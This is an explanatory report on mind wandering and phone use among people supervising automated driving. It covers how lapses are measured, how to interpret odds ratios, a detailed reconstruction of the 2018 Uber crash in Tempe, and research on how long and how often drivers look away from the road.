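# Mind wandering and phone use while supervising automated driving

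## The supervising driver's task and how lapses are recorded

In supervised automation, the car steers and controls its speed while a person watches the road and stays ready to take over. Car owners supervise driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot and Cadillac's Super Cruise, mostly on motorways. Companies also pay people to supervise prototypes that may one day need no driver. In both cases, the person has less to do than an ordinary driver but still has to notice everything an ordinary driver would.

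People are bad at this kind of watching, as psychologists knew long before cars could steer themselves. *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) traces the finding to experiments on prolonged visual search in the 1940s. It also cites an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. A designer brings in a machine because it should do the job better than a person, then asks that person to check that the machine is doing it properly. A lapse is any period in which the supervising driver's eyes, hands or thoughts are on something other than the driving.

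### What the car does and what it leaves to the driver

The standard vocabulary comes from the engineering body SAE International, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels of automation, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). At Level 1 the car handles either steering or speed. At Level 2 it handles both together, usually by pairing lane centering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car in front. A Level 3 car does all of the driving under certain conditions, but the driver must respond when it requests help. A Level 4 car needs no human to fall back on within set limits, and a Level 5 car needs none anywhere.

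For a supervising driver, the important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 driver is still responsible for what SAE International calls "object and event detection and response", which means noticing hazards such as a stopped lorry or a cyclist and responding to them. The car may well brake for the lorry by itself, but the driver should not rely on it to do so. Perez and colleagues write that the driver must be ready to resume control at all times, with little or no warning.

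Two aspects of the scheme cause confusion. First, a level applies to the feature that is running, so the same car can be at Level 0 in a side street and at Level 2 on the motorway ten minutes later. Second, a level describes the role the design gives the person, regardless of what the person does, so a car at Level 2 does not move to Level 4 when its driver falls asleep. SAE International gives the example of a driver who ignores the road with adaptive cruise control on. That person still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it".

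A safety driver (US investigators write "vehicle operator") sits in a prototype that its makers intend for Level 4 or 5. The prototype is meant to do all the driving, but it is unfinished and everyone expects it to fail now and then, so the job is much like that of a Level 2 car's owner. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, states in its guidance on choosing and training safety drivers that their sole responsibility is the safe operation of the vehicle (AVSC, 2019).

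The differences are in the conditions around the watching, such as training, phone rules and working hours. Uber's former self-driving division is the best-documented case, because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described its working practices after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), trainees spent at least three weeks in classrooms, on a closed course with motorized dummies, and on public roads. The company taught them to hold their hands just over the wheel and a foot just above the brake. It banned phone use at the wheel and made it grounds for dismissal. Drivers could drive for up to ten hours a day but had to take a break after at most four and a half hours.

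Car owners get none of this. They choose their own trips, can switch the system off when they tire of it, and are monitored only by the car, through attention reminders. Their only task is to supervise the car, whereas Uber's drivers also had to "tag" noteworthy events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. Until the autumn of 2017, a colleague in the passenger seat did the tagging on a laptop. The company then simplified the task and gave it to the driver. A safety driver who looked down at the tablet might therefore have been neglecting the road, following instructions, or quite possibly both.

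### Eyes, hands and thoughts

Lapses of the eyes are the easiest to define. Researchers time an off-road glance from when the eyes leave the road ahead until they return. A mirror check counts as an off-road glance, but it is not a lapse because it is part of driving. Lapses of the hands involve an object such as a phone or a sandwich, and are usually part of a secondary task, which is anything done at the wheel other than driving. Psychologists use the term "mind wandering" for thoughts that drift to something unrelated to the task, often without the person noticing.

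Texting takes a driver's eyes, hands and thoughts all at once, which is one reason it worries safety researchers so much. A hands-free call can occupy a driver's thoughts while leaving their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In *Distracted driving*, Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, summarises evidence that drivers deep in a phone conversation tend to fix their gaze on the centre of the road but may fail to process what they are looking at, which is called inattention blindness. Anyone judging these drivers by their eyes and hands alone would conclude that they were paying full attention.

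### How researchers record a lapse

Cabin video is the most direct record. Small cameras film the driver's face and hands, the road ahead and often the dashboard. Trained coders use a list of definitions to mark when each behaviour starts and stops, and a second coder usually repeats some of the clips so that the team can measure how closely the two agree. Video clearly shows a phone in the hand or a head turned towards a passenger, but it shows little of what is on the phone's screen and can't capture a daydream or anything outside the frame. Volunteers also know they are being filmed, which may change how they behave.

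It can also be hard to tell whether the automation was on. Perez and colleagues had a fleet of 249 vehicles but could use only 47, all Subarus, because only those gave them access to data from the car's internal network. For the rest, they tried to read the dashboard icons from video, with some help from software, but got no usable data. In the 47 cars, they counted a spell of Level 2 driving only if both systems ran together for at least five seconds, and they joined spells separated by gaps of less than five seconds.

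Eye tracking gives finer detail than a human coder can. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (2026), an on-road experiment, drivers wore glasses that tracked their gaze, and software flagged when they looked at the car's display. The experimenters then checked every frame by hand. They discarded glances shorter than a tenth of a second, glances made while the car was coming to a stop, and stretches where the tracker could find neither eye. These choices are sensible, but each shifts the average a little, so glance lengths from two laboratories are rarely quite comparable. Carmakers can also gather such data remotely. *Predicting Multitasking in Manual and Automated Driving with Optimal Supervisory Control* (2025) uses a year of eye-tracking and touchscreen records from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test vehicles, some of which employees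 used for commuting and leisure. Simpler systems track only the head, so they miss glances made with the eyes alone.

Gaze is an imperfect measure of attention, however accurate the eye tracker. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2021) point out in *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* that the area of sharpest vision is only about two degrees across, while the periphery makes up more than 95% of the visual field. Experienced drivers can stay in their lane using peripheral vision alone, so a driver looking at the radio can still see some of the road, but is slow to react when the car ahead brakes. Drivers also miss things they look straight at. Investigators classify the resulting crashes as "looked but failed to see". In a typical case, a driver pulls out of a side road into the path of a motorcycle.

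Phone telematics records phone use without cameras. Apps tied to car insurance log the phone's movement and whether its screen is unlocked. In an IIHS study of nearly 600,000 American trips (described in Carrier Management, 2026), a driver counted as handling the phone when its gyroscope registered a significant rotation while the screen was unlocked. A phone playing a film in a dashboard mount would not count under that rule. For another study, the institute added a measure of passive use, covering any time the screen was unlocked and the driver was not touching it, but navigation may account for much of that, according to IIHS's *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes*. The phone's log also does not show where the driver was looking or, unless it is linked to the car's own data, whether the car was steering itself. People who let an insurer's app monitor their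 driving are probably more careful than most.

Roadside observation, the older alternative, has its own bias. Reagan, Cicchino and Teoh (2024) note in *The utility of telematics data* that observers typically count phone use among drivers stopped at intersections, when crash risk is low.

Surveys are inexpensive and reach far more drivers. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026), a US research charity, surveyed a panel representative of the US population in the summer of 2025 and weighted the answers to match census totals. Weighting corrects for who replies, but not for what people forget or would rather not admit. Still, only drivers can report what they were thinking, and some experimenters collect these reports on the spot with thought probes, which are short questions about what was on the driver's mind just then.

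Crash investigation works backwards from the outcome, mostly through routine police reports, which are poor at detecting phone use. US police recorded phone use in 2024 crashes that killed 437 people, about 1% of road deaths. Reagan considers such figures almost certainly too low, since drivers seldom volunteer that they were on the phone and other evidence is scarce. Using telematics data, IIHS researchers found an unlocked screen or a call in the last 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes, according to *IIHS: Motorists Using Cell Phones More Than Reported* in AASHTO Journal. Police had recorded phone use in under 1% of the same crashes. Some of the unlocked screens were only showing a map, but the gap was nearly as wide when the researchers counted only calls and physical handling.

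A federal investigation is much more thorough. The NTSB can compare cabin video with the vehicle's logs, phone records and an interview with the driver, and one source may supply what another lacks. In the Tempe case, the driver's phone was out of the camera's view, but the streaming companies' records showed that a television show was playing. Crash files do not show how many times drivers did the same thing without crashing.

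### Watching ordinary driving, or setting up a test

A naturalistic study records those uneventful trips. Researchers fit instruments to people's cars, or lend them instrumented ones, and leave the drivers alone for weeks or months. The drivers of the 47 Subarus chose where to go and when to switch on the automation, and they made 49,655 trips covering 191,328 miles. In an on-road experiment, the researcher chooses the route, the task, and which stretches to drive with automation.

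Experiments make it easier to identify causes, but they are less realistic because drivers who know a researcher is assessing them have good reason to behave well. One project that ran both kinds of study, described by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023), found signs in its experiment that drivers may pay more attention to their surroundings under partial automation than when driving manually. That finding may not hold for commuters who have owned the car for a few months and are driving a familiar road.

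### Reading an odds ratio

Both kinds of study often report their results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. In an invented example, coders examine 100 clips of driving with automation on and 100 of manual driving, and note whether the driver in each clip is busy with a secondary task.

| | Secondary task | No secondary task | Odds |
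|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 75 | 25 | 75/25 = 3 |
| Manual driving | 50 | 50 | 50/50 = 1 |

Drivers were busy in 75% of clips with automation on and 50% without it, so they were 1.5 times as likely to be busy with it on. The odds ratio is 3, because the odds of being busy were 3 (75 to 25) with automation on and 1 (50 to 50) without it. This does not mean drivers were three times as likely to be busy, which would require 150 busy clips out of 100.

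With rare events the trouble disappears. If 3 trips in 1,000 end in a crash under one condition and 1 in 1,000 under another, the odds are 3/997 and 1/999, and their ratio is 3.006. In general, if the event has probability *p*₁ under the first condition and *p*₀ under the second,

odds ratio = (*p*₁ / *p*₀) × (1 − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₁).

The first factor is what most readers mean by "times as likely". The second is close to 1 when both probabilities are small but can be large otherwise. Readers can therefore usually interpret an odds ratio as "times as likely" for crashes, which are rare, but that reading is usually wrong for phone use or glances.

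Researchers accept this awkwardness because of how they sample crashes. They typically compare every crash they have with a selection of ordinary clips. Suppose a phone is in use in 30 of 100 crash clips and 125 of 1,000 ordinary ones. The odds ratio is (30/70) / (125/875), which is again 3. If the team had pulled 2,000 ordinary clips, the 125 and the 875 would both have roughly doubled, and the ratio would have stayed about the same. But the proportion of clips that show a crash depends entirely on how many ordinary clips the team chose.

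### Drivers choose when to switch automation on

Even a correctly calculated odds ratio can compare the wrong things, because drivers do not choose at random when to use automation. Perez and colleagues found that motorways made up about 74% of the Level 2 distance for which they knew the road type. Trips that included some Level 2 driving lasted 22.8 minutes on average, against 10 minutes for all trips. They also cite an earlier American study by Russell and colleagues, in which the odds ratio for having the automation on was 2.14 for controlled-access highways compared with business and industrial roads, and 1.88 for clear weather compared with overcast, wet or foggy conditions.

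Automated and manual miles therefore differ in road, traffic and purpose, apart from any difference in the driver's behaviour. These differences can bias comparisons in either direction. Drivers are more tempted to pick up the phone on an empty motorway, whether or not the car is steering, which would make automation look more distracting than it is. But motorways also have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so automation would look safer than it is.

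Intention is even harder to deal with, because a driver may switch the automation on in order to answer a message. The phone use is then the reason for the automation, not a result of it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project under way with Virginia Tech that is studying more than 230 drivers to see whether they do this, and whether they also turn to the system when they are getting drowsy.

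A common partial remedy is to compare periods when the system is active with periods when it is available but switched off, as Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026) do in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*. This excludes manual driving where the system was unavailable, but it doesn't account for why drivers chose to turn the system on or leave it off. A stronger design has the same people leave the automation off on days the researchers pick at random, which keeps the commute the same and removes the driver's choice. This design needs volunteers who will follow the instruction, and it makes a naturalistic study partly an experiment.

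## What the Tempe safety driver was doing before the crash

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted to drive itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car and unhurt.

Naturalistic studies pool thousands of trips, so a single lapse has little effect on their results. In the Tempe case, federal investigators spent twenty months on one lapse. Their evidence shows almost to the second which way Vasquez was looking, but it is much less clear what she was looking at. Her lawyers and the authorities still disagreed about that when the criminal case ended five years after the crash.

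### The drive

Vasquez knew the road well, having completed the same 11.2-mile loop 73 times with the automation on. She had worked for Uber since June 2017. The company had never disciplined her and had given her a performance reward for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB looked for signs of fatigue and found none. She had about seven hours available for sleep the night before the crash, visited family in Tucson the next afternoon, and started her shift at 7:30 p.m.

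About 15 minutes before she set off, the driver took a phone out of a backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console, below the tablet and out of the cabin camera's view. Investigators later noticed a slot there that could hold a phone steady in clear view of the driver's seat, but the video does not show whether she used the slot. Before the car reached a public road, she looked down at that spot several times and seemed to be handling something there.

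The car then spent almost 39 minutes on public roads, 7.5 of them stopped in traffic and 31.5 moving. Vasquez spent 34% of the moving time, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the bottom of the console. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds. It came on her first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the section of North Mill Avenue where the car later hit Herzberg. At the 45 mph speed limit there, a car covers a third of a mile in 26.5 seconds.

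She did respond when the car alerted her. Nineteen minutes and 25 seconds before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging. She took control three seconds later, tagged the event on the tablet, and turned the automation back on ten seconds after that. She did not touch the tablet again, and nothing on it required her to.

The safety driver looked down 23 times in the nearly three minutes before the crash. Seven of those looks lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds.

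### Why the police count differs

In their own review of nine clips from the cabin video, Tempe police counted 204 times that Vasquez looked down, nearly always at the same place near her right knee, according to their report as quoted in Gizmodo's *Uber Driver in Fatal Tempe Crash May Have Been Watching The Voice* (2018). The car was moving during 166 of those looks. It was in motion for 21 minutes and 48 seconds, and she spent 31% of that time looking down, according to Phoenix New Times' *Self-Driving Uber Crash 'Avoidable,' Driver's Phone Playing Video Before Woman Struck*. That is about six and three-quarter minutes.

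The two percentages are close, but the police counted almost ten fewer minutes of moving time than the NTSB, most likely because they looked at less of the drive. They covered 11.8 miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed 'The Voice' just before deadly Arizona crash*. That is only a little more than one lap, and Vasquez was completing her second. The NTSB measured the whole drive from when the car entered a public road. The definitions may also differ slightly, since the NTSB timed looks towards the bottom of the console and the police counted looks down in general.

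News reports often gave the total of 204 looks, the least useful of the police numbers because 38 of those came while the car was standing still. The 166 looks while the car was moving are more informative. They averaged about 2.4 seconds each, at a rate of between seven and eight a minute. The NTSB counted 23 looks in nearly three minutes, which is about the same rate, so Vasquez was probably no more distracted just before the crash than she had been for much of the drive.

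### The last six seconds

Vasquez began her last look down at about the time the car's radar first detected Herzberg. The table shows where she was looking alongside the car's log, both from the NTSB's report. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | What the car's system registered | Vasquez's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Nothing yet | Move down to the console |
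| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classifies her as a vehicle | Down |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an unknown object, which the system treats as stationary | Down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | Down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to bicycle, not in the car's path | Down |
| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around it | Down |
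| 1.2 | Bicycle directly in the car's path; too late to steer around it | Down |
| About 1 | System is holding off braking | Return to the road |
| 0.2 | Alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | On the road |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the wheel, which switches the automation off | On the road |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was moving across the road.

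Uber's engineers worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist, so they programmed a one-second delay before braking, in which the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, and the car gave the driver no signal that it had started. When the delay ended, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. In this case it could not, so with a fifth of a second left, the system sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown. Vasquez had already been looking up for most of a second by then, so the alert cannot have made her look up. She may have just finished another five-second look down.

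### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped

The NTSB worked out what a driver watching the road would have seen. At 5.6 seconds before impact, Herzberg was about 350 feet ahead with nothing blocking the view. But the car was at the end of a curve, and drivers on a curve seldom look outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. At 3.9 seconds, the car reached a straight stretch of road. Herzberg was 243 feet away and just entering the next lane to the left, well within the area that drivers normally scan.

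The car needed about 2.1 seconds of full braking to stop from 44 mph. Subtracting that from 3.9 seconds leaves 1.8 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking (the NTSB gives 1.9), and subtracting it from 5.6 seconds leaves 3.5. The NTSB rounds these figures to "2 to 4 seconds" and concludes that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or at least reduce the force of the impact.

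This method is stricter than it needs to be. It requires the car to be stationary by the moment it actually hit Herzberg, when stopping anywhere short of her would have been enough. Tempe police calculated that the car needed 68.5 feet to stop from 43.5 mph. At that speed, which is 63.8 feet per second, it covers 68.5 feet in about 1.1 seconds. The last chance to stop in time therefore came about 1.1 seconds before impact, not 2.1. In general,

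time left to start braking = (distance to the pedestrian − braking distance) / speed.

The car needed 68.5 feet to brake to a stop and was traveling at 63.8 feet per second, so from 243 feet away a driver had (243 − 68.5) / 63.8, or about 2.7 seconds, to start braking. Vasquez looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop the car even with an instant response.

The police started from a shorter distance, 143 feet, at which they estimated that 85% of motorists could have seen Herzberg. They concluded that Vasquez could have stopped 42.6 feet short of her. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, object in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that this result depends on a reaction time of half a second. The detective told the grand jury that he always used the top of the published range, which his report gave as 1.25 seconds. He had also done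 the calculation with 1.25 seconds and found that the car would have hit Herzberg at 12 mph.

The arithmetic supports the lawyers on this point. In half a second the car travels 32 feet, and braking takes another 68.5, so it stops with 42.6 of the original 143 feet to spare. In 1.25 seconds it travels 80 feet, which leaves 63 feet for a stop that needs 68.5.

The crash may still have been avoidable, because Herzberg was walking and a car that arrived later might have missed her. According to Phoenix New Times, the police calculated that braking would have given her an extra 0.57 seconds, enough to walk 2.64 feet, when she needed 2.1 feet to clear the car. A driver who took 1.25 seconds to react would have delayed the car by almost exactly that long, so the police seem to have based their calculation on the slower reaction time. The calculation is weak evidence on its own, because the margin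 is about six inches and depends on an estimate of her walking speed. The lawyers argue that she was walking faster than the police assumed, but that would have taken her further clear of the car.

The 243-foot starting point is a bigger problem for the defence. Kratter and Morrison cite it and write that the police method, applied to that distance, would have led to "a completely different conclusion". The conclusion is different, but it hurts their case, because a driver who notices Herzberg at 243 feet and takes the full 1.25 seconds to react stops about 95 feet short of her.

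It remains uncertain how quickly an attentive person reacts when supervising a car instead of driving it. The website Visual Expert criticises the police for ignoring evidence that supervisors perform worse than ordinary drivers. Supervisors can be expected to take longer to brake for someone in the road because they first have to judge whether the car will brake by itself. Uber expected its safety drivers to intervene only when a collision was imminent. An attentive supervisor could easily have spent one of the 2.7 available seconds waiting for the car to slow. That would still have left time to stop, though not much, so the NTSB's "likely" seems about right.

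Darkness is a weaker excuse than the published video suggests. Herzberg appears in the forward-facing footage only about two seconds before impact, and Tempe's police chief, who had watched it, told the San Francisco Chronicle that the collision would have been difficult to avoid. But NTSB investigators at the site at the same time of night could see considerably more than the camera recorded. In a police test four days after the crash, an officer driving at 5 mph saw a colleague in dark clothing, holding a bicycle, from 637 feet away. The officer knew to expect somebody there, so that distance is far too long to expect of an ordinary driver.

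### What she was looking at

"The car didn't see it," Vasquez told an officer at the scene, and she said it had "shot out in front", according to ABC15's *Tempe police release new video from deadly self driving Uber crash*. She told police that her personal and work phones were both in the car but that she had not been using them. In her NTSB interview, she said that her personal phone was in her purse and her work phone was on the passenger seat. She also said that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it for more than 19 minutes.

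The police obtained warrants for her viewing history from Hulu, YouTube and Netflix. Hulu's records showed her account streaming an episode of the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. That period covers the car's whole time on public roads and ends about a minute after the crash. YouTube and Netflix reported no viewing at the time. According to Gizmodo, Hulu first sent the police another customer's records by mistake, then corrected the error.

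The police concluded that Vasquez had probably been watching the show, based on these records and the video of her placing a phone in the console. Their report also noted that she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh while looking down. The NTSB likewise identified the phone in the console as her personal one.

Her lawyers later argued that both had confused two phones. Vasquez had a work phone in a black case and a personal phone in a shiny gold one. The lawyers write that the phone she puts down near her right knee at the start of the shift is black, while the one streaming Hulu was the gold one. The police's own data extraction found the Hulu app on the gold phone and no media app except YouTube on the black one. After the crash, the video shows her turning to her right and picking up the gold phone from what appears to be the passenger seat, and the phone's call log confirms that she used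 it to make her calls.

On this account, *The Voice* was playing only as audio through the car's speakers. Kratter and Morrison (2022) write in *Demand For Dismissal* that Uber encouraged its drivers to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to stay alert. The lawyers say the safety driver was looking at the black phone to read messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace chat app. They say drivers had to follow these messages continually and answer them promptly or face a reprimand.

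The colour of the phone cases is the strongest evidence for the defence. If the lawyers describe the footage accurately, the police account can be true only if Vasquez swapped the phones out of the camera's view. This should have been easy to check, but according to the lawyers' letter, the prosecutors never addressed the substance of the argument and replied that she could present this "alternative account" at trial.

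Other facts give little reason to prefer one account over the other. Hulu's records show that an episode was playing, but not whether anyone was watching it. Vasquez could have been laughing at a scene on the screen, at something she heard, or at a colleague's message. Her 26.5-second look fits a television show somewhat better than a short message, but a busy chat channel can hold a person's attention for that long.

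There is much less evidence that she was reading Slack. The app was on both phones, but the extracted data contained no Slack messages. The lawyers believe the police software of 2018 could not detect them. Their account also conflicts with Uber's ban on phones at the wheel, which a spokeswoman restated to the Los Angeles Times. Uber could still have expected its drivers to answer messages despite the ban, but showing that it did would take its internal records or other drivers' testimony.

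Neither account fits what Vasquez first told investigators. She said her work phone was on the passenger seat and her personal phone was in her purse, but her lawyers said the work phone was by her knee and the personal one was on the seat. If she had been reading messages because her employer required it, that would have been natural to mention, yet she said she had been using the tablet. She may have misremembered after the shock of the crash, or been afraid to admit using either phone.

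Vasquez's eyes were off the road for the same number of seconds in both accounts. Reading work messages is as much a lapse in supervision as watching television, and Herzberg would have been equally hard to notice during either. The accounts differ on who was responsible for the distraction. If the police were right, Vasquez brought it into the car in breach of company rules, whereas if her lawyers were right, Uber gave her a second task that she could not do while watching the road.

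### Causes, charge and plea

In November 2019, before the lawyers set out their two-phone account, the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her personal phone had visually distracted her throughout the trip. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing its drivers ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency to check a system poorly because it seldom fails. It attributed all three failings to the company's poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

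The report also criticises Uber for disabling the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking whenever its own system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with those features on and the sensors working perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 of them without any help from the driver, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, while Vasquez was still looking down. Her lawyers say that Uber had told its drivers these features were always on, so she believed she had them as a backup.

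Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In Arizona, that charge requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take. The NTSB had called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and her lawyers argued that typical behaviour cannot, by definition, be a gross deviation. That argument goes too far, because speeding is common and can still be grossly negligent. But their complaint about the grand jury's comparison was fair. They said prosecutors had let the jurors measure Vasquez against someone driving an ordinary car, rather than against other people supervising automated ones.

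Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, so the case never went to trial. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. The offence was an undesignated felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months of unsupervised probation and told the judge that Uber should share the blame, partly because it had sent her out without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Prosecutors had earlier declined to charge Uber.

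## How long and how often drivers look away from the road

The Tempe safety driver's looks down averaged about 2.4 seconds, but one lasted 26.5 seconds. A single long look is more dangerous than several short ones that add up to the same time, so researchers report how many glances are long as well as how long a typical glance is.

### Two drivers with the same total

Two hypothetical drivers, Anna and Ben, are each travelling at 70 mph, or about 103 feet per second. In one minute, both spend 12 seconds looking away from the road. Anna looks away 12 times for one second each, while Ben looks away twice for six seconds each. Both cover about 1,230 feet without watching the road, but Anna never goes more than about 103 feet before looking up, while Ben twice goes about 616 feet, over a tenth of a mile.

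Now suppose the car ahead brakes at a random moment in that minute. Anna and Ben are equally likely to be looking away when it happens (a chance of one in five), but Anna will look up within a second. Ben will take three seconds on average, and could take six. If a driver can leave a hazard unseen for *t* seconds and still avoid a crash, then a look of length *L* is dangerous only if the hazard appears in its first *L* − *t* seconds. So

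share of dangerous moments = sum of (*L* − *t*) over all looks longer than *t* / total driving time.

With 1.5 seconds to spare, the share is zero for Anna. For Ben it is 2 × 4.5 / 60, or 15%.

The average glance length can hide long looks. If Ben also took 20 half-second looks at his mirrors, his average would fall from six seconds to one, the same as Anna's, but his two long looks would be just as dangerous.

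*A Looming Crisis* (Liang, Lee and Horrey, 2014) describes a proposal that a driver's longest glances are more relevant to crash risk than the average glance length. *How Dangerous Is Looking Away From the Road?* provides some evidence for this. It compared 24 algorithms for predicting crashes and near-crashes from drivers' glances, and those that used the length of the current glance did better than those that used the driver's recent history of glances.

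### Where the two-second figure comes from

Most researchers count a glance away from the road as long if it lasts more than two seconds, and they often say that looking away for two seconds doubles the risk of a crash or near-crash. The estimate of doubled risk comes from *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk* (2006) by Klauer, Dingus and colleagues, which used data from the 100-Car Study, an 18-month recording of everyday manual driving in a US metropolitan area.

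For each crash or near-crash, the researchers added up the time the driver spent looking away from the road, from five seconds before the triggering event, such as the car ahead braking, to one second after it. They excluded events in which the driver of the instrumented car was not at fault. They did the same sum for 5,000 six-second clips of ordinary driving. The table gives odds ratios comparing drivers who looked away for each length of time with drivers who never looked away.

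| Total time looking away in the six seconds | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.5 seconds | 1.31 | 0.91 to 1.89 |
| 0.5 to 1 second | 0.82 | 0.60 to 1.13 |
| 1 to 1.5 seconds | 0.92 | 0.65 to 1.31 |
| 1.5 to 2 seconds | 1.26 | 0.89 to 1.79 |
| More than 2 seconds | 2.19 | 1.72 to 2.78 |

Only the last confidence interval excludes 1, so the researchers can be confident of a difference only for totals above two seconds. Because crashes and near-crashes are rare, it is fair to read the odds ratio of 2.19 as "about twice as likely."

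But the two seconds are a total, and people often cite them as the length of one glance. Kotseruba and Tsotsos, for example, attribute a finding about single glances of more than two seconds to the 100-Car data. The mistake is easy to make because the summary by Klauer and colleagues switches between total time and "eyeglance durations" within one sentence. A driver who looked away three times for 0.8 seconds each would also fall in the bottom row of the table. That row mixes drivers like Anna with drivers like Ben, and the arithmetic above suggests that a single look of more than two seconds is probably worse than the row's average.

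According to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, this finding influenced the guidelines of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Under these guidelines, an in-car device is unsuitable if it makes drivers look away from the road for more than two seconds at a time, or for more than 12 seconds in total to finish a task.

Risk also depends on what the driver is looking at. In the 100-Car data, looking away from the road for driving-related reasons, such as checking mirrors, had an odds ratio of 0.45, so drivers doing this were safer than average. Klauer and colleagues suggest that people who check their mirrors tend to be alert.

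### Most crashes follow short glances

Data from a larger American project, the second Strategic Highway Research Program, later allowed a check on the two-second figure. The National Academies' *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (2014) examines the project's rear-end crashes and near-crashes using the same six-second window. Looking away for more than two seconds in total had an odds ratio of 2.0 compared with randomly chosen clips of ordinary driving, and 2.1 compared with clips matched to each event. An earlier matched reanalysis of the 100-Car data gave a lower figure, 1.6. The estimate of roughly double has therefore held up fairly well, though the true figure could be somewhat lower.

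In the newer data, risk also depended heavily on when drivers looked away. Most of these events began when the brake lights of the car ahead came on. The estimated odds of a crash were 9.3 times as high when drivers had their eyes off the road throughout the two seconds around that moment as when they did not look away at all. The margin of error is wide because there were few crashes, but looks away four or five seconds before the brake lights came on had a much weaker link with the outcome.

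Most of the crashes involved a glance of less than two seconds, which seems to contradict the two-second rule. The National Academies analysis attributes these crashes to a mismatch between the length of the last glance and the speed at which the situation changed. Typically, the driver looked away just before the gap to the car ahead began to close and looked back too late. Even a one-second glance can be too long if the gap is short and the car ahead brakes hard.

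Short glances can cause more crashes in total than long ones, even though each long glance is riskier, because short glances are so much more common. Suppose that 95 of every 100 glances are short and five are long, and that each long glance is five times as likely to end in a crash. The short glances would then cause 95 crashes for every 25 that the long ones cause. In this example, a rule that eliminated long glances would still leave most of the crashes.

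All of these figures come from manual driving. A Level 2 car will usually brake for the car ahead by itself, so looking away for three seconds is probably less dangerous most of the time. But when the system misses something, the supervising driver has no more time to react than Ben does.

### Longer looks with Autopilot on

Gaspar and Carney, in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who each drove a Tesla Model S for a week while commuting on a busy interstate. They told the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, the drivers spent 74% of the time looking at the road ahead and 13% looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances away were longer, and so was the longest total time they spent looking away during a run of closely spaced off-road glances. Gaspar and Carney suggest that automation may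 make drivers more willing to take long "outlier" glances, which an average hides.

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied the moments when Tesla drivers chose to switch Autopilot off on the motorway. In *Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (2020) by Morando, Gershon and colleagues, drivers looked at the road ahead 64% of the time with Autopilot on and 76% when driving manually. A follow-up, *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (2021), used 290 of these moments to study where drivers looked instead. With Autopilot on, drivers made fewer driving-related glances away from the road, such as mirror checks. Their most frequent and longest off-road glances were down or towards the screen in the centre of the dashboard, and 22% of those lasted more than two seconds. Drivers did not compensate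 by looking at the road for longer between glances away.

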